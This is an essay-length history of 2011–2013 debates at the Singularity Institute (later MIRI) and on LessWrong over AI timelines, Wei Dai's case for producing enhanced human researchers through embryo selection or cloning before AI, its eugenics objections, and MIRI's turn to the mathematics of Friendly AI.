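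The Oxford questionnaire also included a question about which route would come first, which 32 people answered. Eight expected something extremely close to biology, such as an emulation, 12 expected AI substantially inspired by the brain, and 12 expected a completely artificial design. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about 60% of the time, so the answers give no sign that the group favoured any route. The AGI-09 participants strongly favoured designs that combined several approaches, but they chose from a longer list of methods.

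Both groups were biased samples of the people who might know. AGI-09 attracted people who wanted to build such an AI, and presumably few of them thought it was centuries away. Sandberg and Bostrom called their survey an informal poll of a self-selected group and noted that some participants had come in groups that probably shared views. Other audiences had given later dates. AI Impacts lists a 2005 survey of 26 technology experts whose median date for functionally replicating a human brain was 2085. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41% of those who answered expected a full simulation of human intelligence to take more than 50 years.

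Expertise probably doesn't help much with such questions either. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, from a database that Singularity Institute researchers had assembled. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. Many people predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years from the time they were writing. The Oxford median of 39 years is at least outside that range.

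The institute's published estimate was cautious. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defended the claim that there is "a substantial chance we will create human-level AI before 2100". This is enough to justify working on the problem, but it does not help anyone choose a route, because it is consistent with AI arriving in 2030 or in 2095.

### Why the date decides the strategy

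A child from an embryo selected in 2011 would have been born in 2012 and might have started work as a researcher at 24, in 2036. The route is useful for making AI safe only if

year of selection + 25 + years of research needed < year dangerous AI arrives.

Drawing straight lines between the Oxford medians gives AI roughly a 25% chance of arriving by 2036. If the new researchers need ten years to solve Friendly AI, they finish in 2046, when the chance is about 43%. A programme that began in 2011 would therefore have about a 57% chance of finishing before AI arrives. Starting ten years later lowers this to about 48%.

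On those forecasts, embryo selection was a reasonable bet in 2011, judging only by whether the resulting researchers would be ready in time and not by whether they would succeed. Drugs for adults would avoid the twenty-five-year wait for children to grow up, but nobody had a strong enough drug. Emulation would also avoid that wait, but the Oxford roadmap put it around the middle of the century at the earliest.

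Wei Dai also proposed an upper limit, as he saw no point in planning more than a century ahead. If AI took longer than that, he argued, emulation or enhancement would probably produce a Singularity first without any special effort from people like him, so "AI first" would not be a real option. Another participant preferred a limit of 150 years, since civilisation might suffer a setback and both alternatives might be harder than they looked.

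The choice between AI and embryo selection therefore mattered mainly if AI would arrive between about 2036 and 2111. By the same rough method, about half the probability in the Oxford survey falls between those years. Most of the rest is split almost equally between earlier dates, which are too soon for selected children to help, and later dates, by which another route has probably succeeded.

### The same calculation in 2026

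An embryo selected in 2026 would become a researcher in about 2051. In July 2026, the median forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). If the second date is right, selected children will be no older than primary school age when such a system appears.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives much later dates. The median expert put the chance that AGI will exist before 2100 at 80% and, if it does, gave a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. The experts' two figures together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so embryo selection would still have about a 60% chance of producing researchers in time.

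Part of the difference comes from how the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI, which must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could be dangerous long before it met that standard. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 60% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for people deciding whether to rely on embryo selection.

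Trends in what AI can do support the earlier dates. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In May 2026, it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Halstead estimated in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that this length doubles every four to four and a half months. A working year of 2,000 hours is about seven doublings from 16 hours, so the trend would reach it in the second half of 2028. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an AI that completes year-long tasks half the time may still be unable to do a researcher's job.

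*FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* argues against reading too much into such progress. It says that most of what current systems can do comes from copying enormous amounts of human work, rather than from building up knowledge through their own thinking. If so, progress could slow down where there is little human work to copy. Research mathematics is a difficult case for this view. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026 (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many have proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Results in open-ended research are less impressive. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both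 results.

Some of the forecasts now look too slow. The AGI-09 median for the Turing test was 2040, but in 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who had five-minute conversations with both a person and GPT-4.5 took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The milestones from the Oxford survey have also come in an unexpected order. Asked what would show that human-level AI was at most five years away, several participants named the emulation of a mammal, such as a dog or a monkey, which nobody has achieved. One of these participants also named AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones, which now seem much closer.

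The even split between the three routes has also proved inaccurate. Emulation is far behind, and today's neural networks fall somewhere between the other two.

The Uncertain Future also treated AI and global catastrophe as independent events, either of which would end business as usual. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts who considered a future with rapid AI progress attributed about two thirds of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a very large one occurred.

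## Wei Dai's 2011 case for producing more geniuses before building AI

Anyone who wanted smarter humans to come before AI had to explain what today's humans lacked. Wei Dai offered an explanation in two LessWrong posts in 2011. In the first, he listed every way he could think of that humanity, or at least human values, might survive the Singularity. In the second, he asked which of these futures people should try to bring about, which he thought was the logical next question.

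His list had three main branches, depending on whether uploading, intelligence amplification or AI written as code came first. The amplification branch included drugs, brain-computer links, gradual genetic enhancement chosen by parents, and a project, probably run by a government, to "clone a million von Neumanns". John von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who made major contributions to quantum theory, game theory and computer design, and several famous colleagues thought he had the quickest mind they had ever met. The branch ended with the question "Upload or code?", because enhanced people would still have to choose how to go further.

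One reader objected that amplification and AI are not real alternatives, since people already think with the help of machines and will increasingly do so. Wei Dai suggested looking at the point when purely machine minds will surpass augmented humans in total intelligence, power and wealth. If the augmented humans are already far above today's level by then, amplification came first. He also added a category for the two developing together.

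### Two thresholds

Wei Dai argued that there must be a minimum level of intelligence below which people have almost no chance of building a Friendly AI. Humans seemed to him "at best just barely smart enough" to build a superintelligent unfriendly AI, and he thought it would be surprising if both kinds of AI required the same minimum intelligence to build.

Let *U* be the ability needed to build an unfriendly AI, *F* the ability needed to build a Friendly one, and *H* the ability of the best human researchers. *F* is at least as high as *U*, since a Friendly AI has to meet every requirement of an unfriendly one and more. If *H* is only slightly above *U*, humans can build a Friendly AI only if *F* falls in the narrow gap between *U* and *H*. If *F* is above *H*, they can build only an unfriendly one.

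He proposed raising *H* by investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people at von Neumann's level, which he took to be an IQ of 180 or more. Until those children grew up, people would try to reduce other existential risks and delay all significant work on AI. He also considered enhancing adults with drugs or surgery, and creating emulations and then enhancing them. He thought that if an amplification project ended in disaster, the resulting future would at least be more likely to reflect some human values.

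He gave no estimate of *F*, but he wrote that if building a Friendly AI took at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there would be no point in pushing for AI first. On the usual bell curve, only about one person in 76 billion reaches 200, so probably nobody alive does.

Wei Dai also thought that the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI would rise and then fall as the builders' intelligence increased, forming an inverted U. People of low ability can't build a powerful AI, while people of very high ability can build one safely or recognise that they should not try. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

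| Ability of the builders | Chance they build a powerful AI | Chance it is unfriendly if they do | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below today's best | 5% | 99% | 5% |
| Today's best | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| Slightly higher | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| Von Neumann's level throughout | 95% | 30% | 29% |

The curve is a problem for Wei Dai's own plan. If humans are only just able to build an unfriendly AI, they are still on the rising side of the curve, and making them slightly smarter increases the danger. Enhancement has to take researchers past the peak, and everyone else has to refrain from building AI until then. The plan depends on this delay, which is the part Wei Dai said least about.

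### Whether the thresholds are real

Several replies disputed the claim that humans are barely smart enough. One participant thought humans were far above the threshold if they had 500 years, arguing that they had developed probability theory within the last 500 years, utility theory within the last 100 and a formal theory of causality within the last 50, and that even one fundamental breakthrough a century would probably be enough. Wei Dai answered that he was thinking of the next hundred years. Another participant observed that humans seem barely smart enough to do many things, especially when those things are just becoming possible. This is a good objection, because it means that the impression comes from the timing and is little evidence about human intelligence.

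A related reply was that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence. Humans invented windmills and later space shuttles without the species becoming more intelligent in between. Wei Dai asked whether a somewhat less intelligent humanity might have invented windmills but never space shuttles, since a windmill needs only mechanical intuition and trial and error, while a shuttle needs higher mathematics. The reply was that such people would probably build shuttles eventually, but take much longer, as long as they developed scientific institutions and their civilisation didn't collapse.

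If that is right, the thresholds are really a matter of time. Let *T*<sub>F</sub> be the time that researchers need to build a Friendly AI and *T*<sub>U</sub> the time until somebody builds an unfriendly one. A good outcome requires

*T*<sub>F</sub> < *T*<sub>U</sub>,

and smarter researchers will probably reduce both. Enhancement helps only if it reduces *T*<sub>F</sub> by enough more than *T*<sub>U</sub> to change the order. One critic asked Wei Dai for evidence of this. He wanted a reason to believe that, if people at von Neumann's level built a general AI, it would be at least twice as likely to be Friendly as one built by merely very intelligent people.

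Wei Dai had no direct evidence for his case, but he argued that if even von Neumann's equals could not attempt a Friendly AI without unacceptable risk, they would realise this and look for a more indirect route. He also thought that smarter people would be less tempted to skip safety because it would be less of an extra burden for them, and that the danger would be more obvious to them. Another participant was not convinced, objecting that getting such people to work on reducing AI risk "is itself an alignment problem", since they might decide to speed up AI or do nothing.

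Von Neumann is an awkward example for Wei Dai. He helped design the plutonium bomb, worked on the hydrogen bomb, and reportedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. He understood the danger of nuclear weapons but did not conclude that people should stop building them.

The history of AI since 2011 supports part of the argument. Companies built today's systems largely by trial and error with enormous computing power, while the theory of how to make such systems safe has lagged far behind, roughly as one would expect if *F* is well above *U*. But this history also suggests that the threshold for powerful AI depends on computing power as well as on the builders' intelligence. As computers get cheaper, *U* falls and more people pass it, so Wei Dai's delay becomes harder to maintain each year.

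### Planning for either outcome

Other participants thought that AI would arrive too soon, because economic and political pressure would produce it within a few decades once people were able to build it. When Wei Dai posted his list of scenarios, one reader had called genetic engineering of embryos "almost totally impotent" because it was so slow. Another replied that embryo selection already existed and lacked only knowledge of the relevant genes, so the first selected children might be adults within 30 years. Given the forecasts of the time, it was reasonable to bet that they would grow up before AI arrived, but that is a much worse bet in 2026.

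Vladimir Nesov, a regular writer on LessWrong, thought some organisation should plan in advance how to use uploading or intelligence enhancement for Friendly AI, in case either became available. It might try to be the first to run a team of accelerated, uploaded Friendly AI researchers. It could also write better textbooks on the theory, so that smarter people in future would be more likely to get it right. He suggested the Singularity Institute might form such a team. He did not think this looked like a top priority yet, but expected it to become one within 20 years, when it might be too late for some of the most useful preparation.

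The plan is attractive because a textbook is useful whoever reads it, and writing one would be much cheaper than a cloning programme. But the plan does little to speed up enhancement, and a textbook that explains how intelligence works could also help people building unfriendly AI.

Another participant questioned whether anybody needed a superintelligence soon. A group of people with IQs of about 250 might cure ageing, end scarcity and colonise space on their own. They could then develop AI in small steps, using systems with an IQ of 100 to help with the theory of Friendly AI before building systems with an IQ of 150. AI companies now have a similar plan, in which they hope each generation of models will help make the next one safe, but they are trying it without enhanced humans and under strong pressure to move quickly.

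### Muehlhauser's doubts

Others shared Wei Dai's preference. He reported that Justin Shovelain had independently written and circulated a draft arguing for "IA first", meaning intelligence amplification, and that most of the two dozen people who saw it agreed or nearly agreed. Because Shovelain chose the readers, their agreement is weak evidence that the argument was right and better evidence of what insiders thought. It fits the 2009 workshop poll, in which most participants preferred emulation to come before AI.

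In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, by then head of the institute, which had just become MIRI, used Shovelain's notes for an answer of his own. He stressed that it was a quick sketch and that colleagues, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with parts of it. He discussed five considerations:

1. Friendly AI might need a large team with IQs above 200, while people with IQs of 130–170 could build an unfriendly one given a few more decades, a lot of computing power and trial and error. Muehlhauser doubted this. He thought that people in the 130–170 range could solve Friendly AI in 50–150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not in a race.
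2. Friendly AI researchers might keep an enhancement technique secret and use it only themselves. He thought this would be very hard, unless the technique had a drawback such as a 10% chance of causing cancer, which might put off everyone except the most committed.
3. If many people used a powerful technique, it would speed up economic growth and science in general. He considered this one of the most important points, and leaned towards thinking that it would be harmful.
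4. Enhancement might improve people's rationality and philosophical ability, so that more of them took AI's dangers seriously. He was not convinced that the effect would be large.
5. Enhancement might make AI development depend more on the designers' understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge. He credited this point to Shulman and thought it was true but too small to change the outcome.

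In his first and fourth answers, Muehlhauser was not confident that rationality and philosophical skill improve with IQ above about 140. He thought that if ordinary clever people failed to solve Friendly AI, it would probably be because they lacked these skills. He knew too many people with very high IQs who would be happy with an AI that maximised Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how hard something is to describe briefly, even though such an AI might fill the universe with random noise. He also cited Stanovich, whose research had already raised problems for Roko's proposal.

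Muehlhauser's evidence was thin. He claimed that atheism, which he treated as a sign of rationality, increases with IQ even above 140. When a reader could not find this in the study he had linked, he acknowledged that the study showed only that the most prestigious scientists were more atheistic than other scientists. He believed for other reasons that many of them had IQs above 140, but said that explaining them all would have taken many hours. Another reader thought he had asked the wrong question, arguing that a team with IQs of 150 might be able to build a Friendly AI, but a team with IQs above 200 would presumably be less likely to *think* it had built one when it had not. This reply is strong if the first serious mistake would be fatal.

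The third consideration is the most damaging to Wei Dai's case. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) explained that work on general AI is easier to divide among many people than work on Friendly AI. Suppose, for example, that an unfriendly AI needs 60 years at the present rate but the work divides perfectly, while a Friendly AI needs a chain of discoveries that takes 50 years. The Friendly AI arrives first. If enhancement then produces four times as many able researchers, the unfriendly AI takes only 15 years, but the Friendly one still takes about 50. Even if the new researchers also think twice as fast, the unfriendly AI takes seven and a half years and the Friendly one takes 25.

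The example shows why adding more geniuses could be worse than adding none, and why Wei Dai's argument depended on the delay. The result would be different if AI research also depended on a long chain of insights. MIRI concluded that nobody knew whether powerful genetic enhancement would raise or lower the chances of a Friendly AI.

### Benson-Tilsen's reply

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, returned to the question in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He conceded that some of the additional smart people would work on building AI, but expected enhancement to reduce the danger overall.

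His most important argument is that good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Trial and error also helps careless developers more, because people who only want a powerful AI can fail a hundred times and learn from each failure. People trying to build a safe one may have only one chance, so they have to work out in advance what would go wrong, and they benefit more from extra intelligence. This is a better reason than any Wei Dai gave for expecting enhancement to reduce *T*<sub>F</sub> by more than *T*<sub>U</sub>. It is less convincing if people can learn most of what they need to know about safety from weaker systems that fail without killing anyone.

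Benson-Tilsen also argued that millions of geniuses would cure diseases and produce so much else that people would have less reason to want AI. This might weaken the public case for building it, but it would do less to sway companies that expect to profit or governments that fear falling behind. The geniuses would also have to arrive before AI did.

Wei Dai thought that smarter AI researchers would be more likely to notice that they were building something deadly. The builders would also find it harder to keep up morale if many people who were obviously more capable than they were said it was deadly. There is some evidence against this. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, and all three companies went on building more powerful systems. Understanding the danger did not stop them, because each could expect its competitors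 to continue if it stopped.

Benson-Tilsen answered the objection that society directs too many clever people into AI by saying that this is itself a hard problem that needs more brainpower. The same answer could be given to almost any objection to enhancement, so it doesn't help decide whether enhancement is safe. People in the LessWrong discussions had raised a simpler worry, that enhanced people "would just get better at being crazy". One suggestion was to study separately how intelligence, reflectiveness and altruism affect the choice of what to work on, but nobody in the debate had the data.

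### The arithmetic of embryo selection

Wei Dai described cloning and embryo selection as known ways of producing more geniuses. For selection, a couple goes through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads the DNA of each embryo, and the couple implants the one with the highest predicted IQ. The expected gain over choosing at random is

gain = *s* × *z<sub>n</sub>*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos and *z<sub>n</sub>* is the average height, in standard deviations, of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve.

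Shulman and Bostrom calculated what this might achieve in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they took *s* to be 7.5 IQ points. This corresponds to additive genetic effects accounting for half of the population's variation in IQ, since about half of that genetic variation occurs among full siblings: 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5.

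| Number of embryos | *z<sub>n</sub>* | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |

Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds only about seven points, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. Most IVF patients have far fewer than 100 embryos.

The value of *s* also has to come from a real predictor. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern estimated that common genetic variants could explain at least a third of the variation in intelligence scores, which limited the gain from ten embryos to about nine points. The best predictor available in 2016 would have given about three. The best embryo may also fail to survive freezing or to implant, and the pregnancy may miscarry. After allowing for such losses in two groups of patients, Gwern put the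 gain at 0.39 and 0.68 points, too little for anyone to notice.

The scores have improved since then. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that a 2019 study in *Cell* estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from choosing among five embryos and three from choosing among ten. In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a model that it claims can raise these gains to about five and seven points. The company's backers include the Founders Fund of Peter Thiel, who was also an early donor to the Singularity Institute. Nucleus advertised "14 IQ points", but this is the difference between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, and few couples would otherwise have chosen the lowest.

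Nucleus's figures are at least consistent with one another. It says its score accounts for about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability between siblings. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, then

*s* = 10.6 × √0.19 ≈ 4.6,

and 4.6 × 1.54 is about seven points. A sceptical simulation comes close to this too. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the average gain from ten embryos is about six points, less than the eight-point difference typically found when one person takes a test twice, 30 days apart. The dispute is therefore less about the average than about what it means for a particular child.

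A score that explains 19% of the variation identifies the smarter of two siblings about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With ten embryos, it will usually miss the one that would have become the smartest. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify that embryo, and the company said it would appeal. It is also uncertain what the score measures. Nucleus tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, using a short reasoning test from the UK Biobank, a large medical research database, instead of a full IQ test.

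Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* lists Genomic Prediction, Orchid and Herasight as other companies that offer selection using such scores, and warns that the scores partly reflect where people live and how well off they are. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, since they usually grow up in the same home. The scores also work poorly for people whose ancestors are not European, which comparing siblings does not solve. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) says Herasight screens embryos for disease, height, longevity and IQ.

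In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called such screening "nascent and unproven" and concluded that doctors should not yet use it in patients. According to Gwern, the first child from an embryo selected on several such scores was born in mid-2020, so nobody can yet compare these children's adult abilities with the predictions.

### From seven points to von Neumann

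Even if the predictions are right, selection of this kind won't produce many geniuses. If every couple in the world used it and the average IQ rose by seven points, the share of people with an IQ of at least 180 would rise from about one in 20 million to at most one in 1.8 million. The increase would actually be smaller, because always choosing high-scoring embryos also narrows the spread of IQs. Most couples won't go through IVF for seven points, and Gwern doubted that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever use it.

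Cloning would be far more powerful. As an illustration, suppose that a clone's IQ correlates with the donor's at 0.8, which is near the upper end of estimates from identical twins raised apart. Clones of donors with an IQ of 180 would then average

100 + 0.8 × 80 = 164,

with a standard deviation of nine points, and about 4% would reach 180. A million clones would include nearly 40,000 such people, compared with a few hundred in the whole world in 2011. If the correlation is only 0.6, the average falls to 148 and about 0.4% reach 180, which is still about 4,000 people. But as far as anyone knows, nobody has ever cloned a human being. Human cloning is illegal in many countries, and early attempts would probably harm some of the children.

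The other powerful method is iterated embryo selection, the laboratory breeding over several generations that The Uncertain Future included in its model. Shulman described it in 2009, and he and Bostrom later suggested that each generation might take six months or less, so a dozen might fit into six years. Gwern thinks it could raise a trait by many standard deviations, though perhaps not for decades. MIRI thought it might be the only form of amplification, apart from emulation, strong enough to change the odds of getting a Friendly AI first.

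The method requires making human sperm and eggs from stem cells. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, forecasters on Metaculus expect the first birth from such cells in the 2030s. Making repeated cycles safe would take further years, and the children would then need about 25 years to become researchers. The selection parents can buy in 2026 is too weak for Wei Dai's purpose, and the forms that might be strong enough do not exist.

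### The charge of eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children or which children they have. In the first half of the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people in its name, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and murdered many disabled people. Critics see plans to breed more intelligent humans as a continuation of the same idea. The philosopher Robert Sparrow called repeated embryo selection in the laboratory "in vitro eugenics". His article was the subject of the LessWrong post *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*.

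Some participants used the word "eugenics" themselves. One reader, replying to Muehlhauser, suggested that MIRI might pay for its employees to use "intelligence-enhancing eugenics technologies" and that the employees could raise their children to care about Friendly AI. In a LessWrong discussion of Shulman and Bostrom's work, another reader praised bloggers who claim that human populations differ innately in intelligence. Embryo selection does not depend on any such claim, but critics have some reason to worry about who supports it.

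The usual defence is that parents would choose freely and nobody would prevent anyone else from having children. Philosophers sometimes call this "liberal eugenics". It works quite well against the comparison with forced sterilisation when a couple is choosing among their own embryos. It works less well for Wei Dai, whose scenarios included a government producing a million clones. Those children would have no genetic connection to the people raising them, and officials would have decided what kind of people to make.

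Free choice can also put pressure on others, because if enough parents select for intelligence, the rest may feel they have to do the same. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that companies such as Herasight push parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, warns that parents may form false expectations and treat a child as an object, and that people who lack the favoured traits may be stigmatised. He wants governments to consider a ban, possibly with a later exception for serious diseases that appear in adulthood.

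The worry about treating children as objects is especially strong here, because the programme would exist to solve a problem that earlier people had failed to solve. Supporters can reply that parents have always had ambitions for their children, and that a selected child is as free as any other to become a musician. But the more the programme respects that freedom, the fewer Friendly AI researchers it will produce.

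Public opinion is mostly against selecting for intelligence. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved. Shulman and Bostrom noted that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval then rose dramatically. This is a reason to expect attitudes to change, though it has no bearing on whether the practice is right.

Wei Dai and others could also appeal to the stakes, since they thought everyone might die without smarter researchers. That risk would justify some unfairness or discomfort if the programme had a good chance of working, but people have used emergencies to justify coercion before, including in eugenics.

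Benson-Tilsen responds to the fear of a genetic elite by proposing to make enhancement widely available, so that the majority can still restrain a reckless few. That would be fairer than reserving it for rich parents or a secret group of researchers. But Muehlhauser feared wide use because it would speed up AI research along with everything else.

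## How technical research became the Singularity Institute's priority, 2011–2013

The Singularity Institute had already put Friendly AI first when Wei Dai made his case in 2011. Yudkowsky had worked on it for about ten years, and the institute did not compare it with enhancement or emulation in the plans it published in 2011 and 2013. Its leaders argued instead about whether their few researchers should do mathematics, study strategy or win supporters.

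Enhancement had a small place in the institute's work until early 2011. In a comment on GiveWell's notes on its conversation that February, Jasen Murray, who ran the visiting fellows programme, said the fellows had been doing "Intelligence augmentation research" as well as decision theory. The programme ended in March, and a summer camp on rationality replaced it.

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 had three core strategies. The first was to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory and related fields, and the others were to attract people and money and to run the organisation better. The plan did not include enhancement or emulation. The institute hoped to find researchers at universities, programming contests and the Mathematical Olympiad. But its priorities for the next year were much broader, including outreach, fundraising, better management and the Singularity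 Summit, which drew about 1,000 people a year. Yudkowsky was to finish his books on rationality before he returned to Friendly AI. Even with another $500,000 a year, the institute planned to hire only two more full-time researchers.

### Muehlhauser's open problems

Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute in April 2011 and was running it by the end of the year. That December, in *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser (2011) wrote that saving the world would require "mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers" to solve a particular set of technical problems before the Singularity. He sorted the problems into safe AI designs, safe AI goals, and strategy.

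His list mentions emulation twice as a possible help with Friendly AI. Under strategy, he asked whether to speed it up so that uploaded people could solve Friendly AI, or whether this would produce dangerous neuromorphic AI first. Under goals, he suggested that the best way to learn what humans value might be to upload some of them and let them think about it at high speed, but he raised the same danger. The list omits amplification, and one reader asked whether anyone had seriously considered it as a safer alternative.

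Muehlhauser was confident that the problems were technical, but he did not know whether researchers should work first on controlling AI or on strategy. He was also unsure whether it would be better to spend seven years raising money and recruiting before doing much research.

Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter ended with recommendations for making a controlled intelligence explosion more likely relative to an uncontrolled one. Their main recommendation was that work on AI safety should advance faster than work on AI's abilities, which applies Bostrom's principle of differential technological development to ideas. This favours Friendly AI research only if the research does more for safety than for AI in general. Muehlhauser had conceded in December that most work on safe designs would bring both Friendly and unfriendly AI closer, especially unfriendly AI. He thought people had to do the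 work anyway, because without it they could build only unfriendly AI.

In 2012 Muehlhauser started a series of posts, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, to answer Wei Dai's question about which direction to nudge the future in. He hoped to cover questions such as how to stabilise the world so that people could work on Friendly AI slowly, and whether there was a safe way to develop uploads. He soon stopped because he had other priorities and would have had to write up a lot of background first. Salamon had meanwhile left to start the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which took over the institute's rationality training, and Shulman was on extended leave. Later that year Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's work on strategy was "bogged down".

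A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who replied to the series thought that Friendly AI probably could not be ready in time. He wanted to explore emulation and "oracle" AI, which only answers questions. He added that even if the Singularity Institute was right about Friendly AI, somebody should look at the alternatives. This was a sensible division of labour for two small groups, and it let the Singularity Institute specialise without everyone having to agree with its choice.

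### Karnofsky's criticism

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, became the institute's most influential critic. In the February 2011 conversation he agreed that unfriendly AI could destroy humanity, but he doubted that the institute had the right team or approach. He wanted to see it succeed at something that many people had tried and few had managed. He suggested that if its staff had unusual insight into AI, they should be able to produce better speech recognition or translation. They answered that spreading knowledge useful for building any general AI could work directly against their mission. This answer was coherent, but it left outsiders unable to tell whether the institute was withholding deep insights or had none.

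Karnofsky published a much longer criticism on LessWrong in May 2012. He made three main objections:

- An AI programmed to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because its designers could easily have made a mistake and could not safely test their theory first. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai on how hard it would be for a small team to justify confidence in its own design.
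- The institute had neglected "tool AI". Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that much more powerful AI might work in the same way.
- The institute's picture of the future required many specific things to be true at once, and he thought the combination very unlikely.

Yudkowsky replied that a tool would not be safe just because a person had to approve its plans. People can check a driving route because they understand roads, but they could not check a superintelligence's plan for curing cancer that way. An honest description of such a plan would have to include the effects people care about, and identifying those effects is a large part of the Friendly AI problem. In his July reply, Muehlhauser accepted much of what Karnofsky had written about how the institute had been run, and argued that it was improving.

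Both sides of the argument about tools were partly right. The language models that companies released in the early 2020s mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky had imagined. But customers also wanted AI to carry out tasks, and the same companies soon turned their models into agents.

Karnofsky's first objection applies mainly to a small team building a Friendly AI by itself, and less to research that outsiders can inspect. The institute was beginning to move toward such research in 2012. *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* suggested that Yudkowsky describe the problems on LessWrong and that a team of researchers then write them up for academics. It estimated that this would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of Muehlhauser's and $40,000.

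### The turn to mathematics

Between January and March 2013 the institute, newly renamed MIRI, spent dozens of hours on planning and consulted more than twenty outside advisers. In April it announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate its research on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI 2013). It left outreach largely to the Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge, which had the prestige of famous universities.

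MIRI distinguished mathematical problems in Friendly AI, which researchers could already state precisely, from philosophical ones, such as how to extrapolate human values, which nobody could. Its main mathematical example was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose an AI reasons in a formal system *T* and wants to build a successor that also uses *T* and acts only when *T* proves that an action is good. To trust the successor, the AI needs to know that if *T* proves an action good, the action is good. But according to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955,

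if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* already proves *P*.

The AI therefore can't accept its successor's future proofs in general, only the conclusions it can already prove. It could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

At a workshop in November 2012, four participants found a way round a related difficulty, Alfred Tarski's theorem that a formal language of this kind cannot define its own truth. They used probabilities instead of truth. If *P*(*φ*) is the probability that a system gives to a statement *φ*, it can satisfy

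if *a* < *P*(*φ*) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(*φ*) < *b*") = 1.

The system can be certain of its own degrees of belief to any precision, though not exactly. The result is elegant, but nobody knew how to use it in a working AI.

MIRI gave three reasons for preferring mathematics to strategy research. Few people could do good strategic work, and newcomers could not easily catch up because experienced people had written down so little of their thinking. MIRI also had Yudkowsky, who had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory. Finally, a mathematician could become interested in a clear problem without sharing MIRI's views about the future. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft of the probability result within hours of it appearing online. Later workshops would cost only about $5,000 each, so MIRI could try the approach cheaply before hiring anyone.

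The early results supported the argument about recruitment. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, its workshops drew 227 serious applicants between June and December. MIRI judged 60 of them promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 were people MIRI had hardly known before. A list of recommended courses helped one newcomer, Nate Soares, learn enough mathematics to take part. He became MIRI's executive director two years later.

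Wei Dai thought MIRI was neglecting strategy. He told Muehlhauser that good strategic ideas were not so hard to get, since he found it easy to write down his own. Muehlhauser believed that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of these ideas, often years earlier, without publishing them. Wei Dai asked whether it wasn't crazy to leave such important thinking in a few people's heads. Muehlhauser agreed, and said he had tried many ways to get them to write faster.

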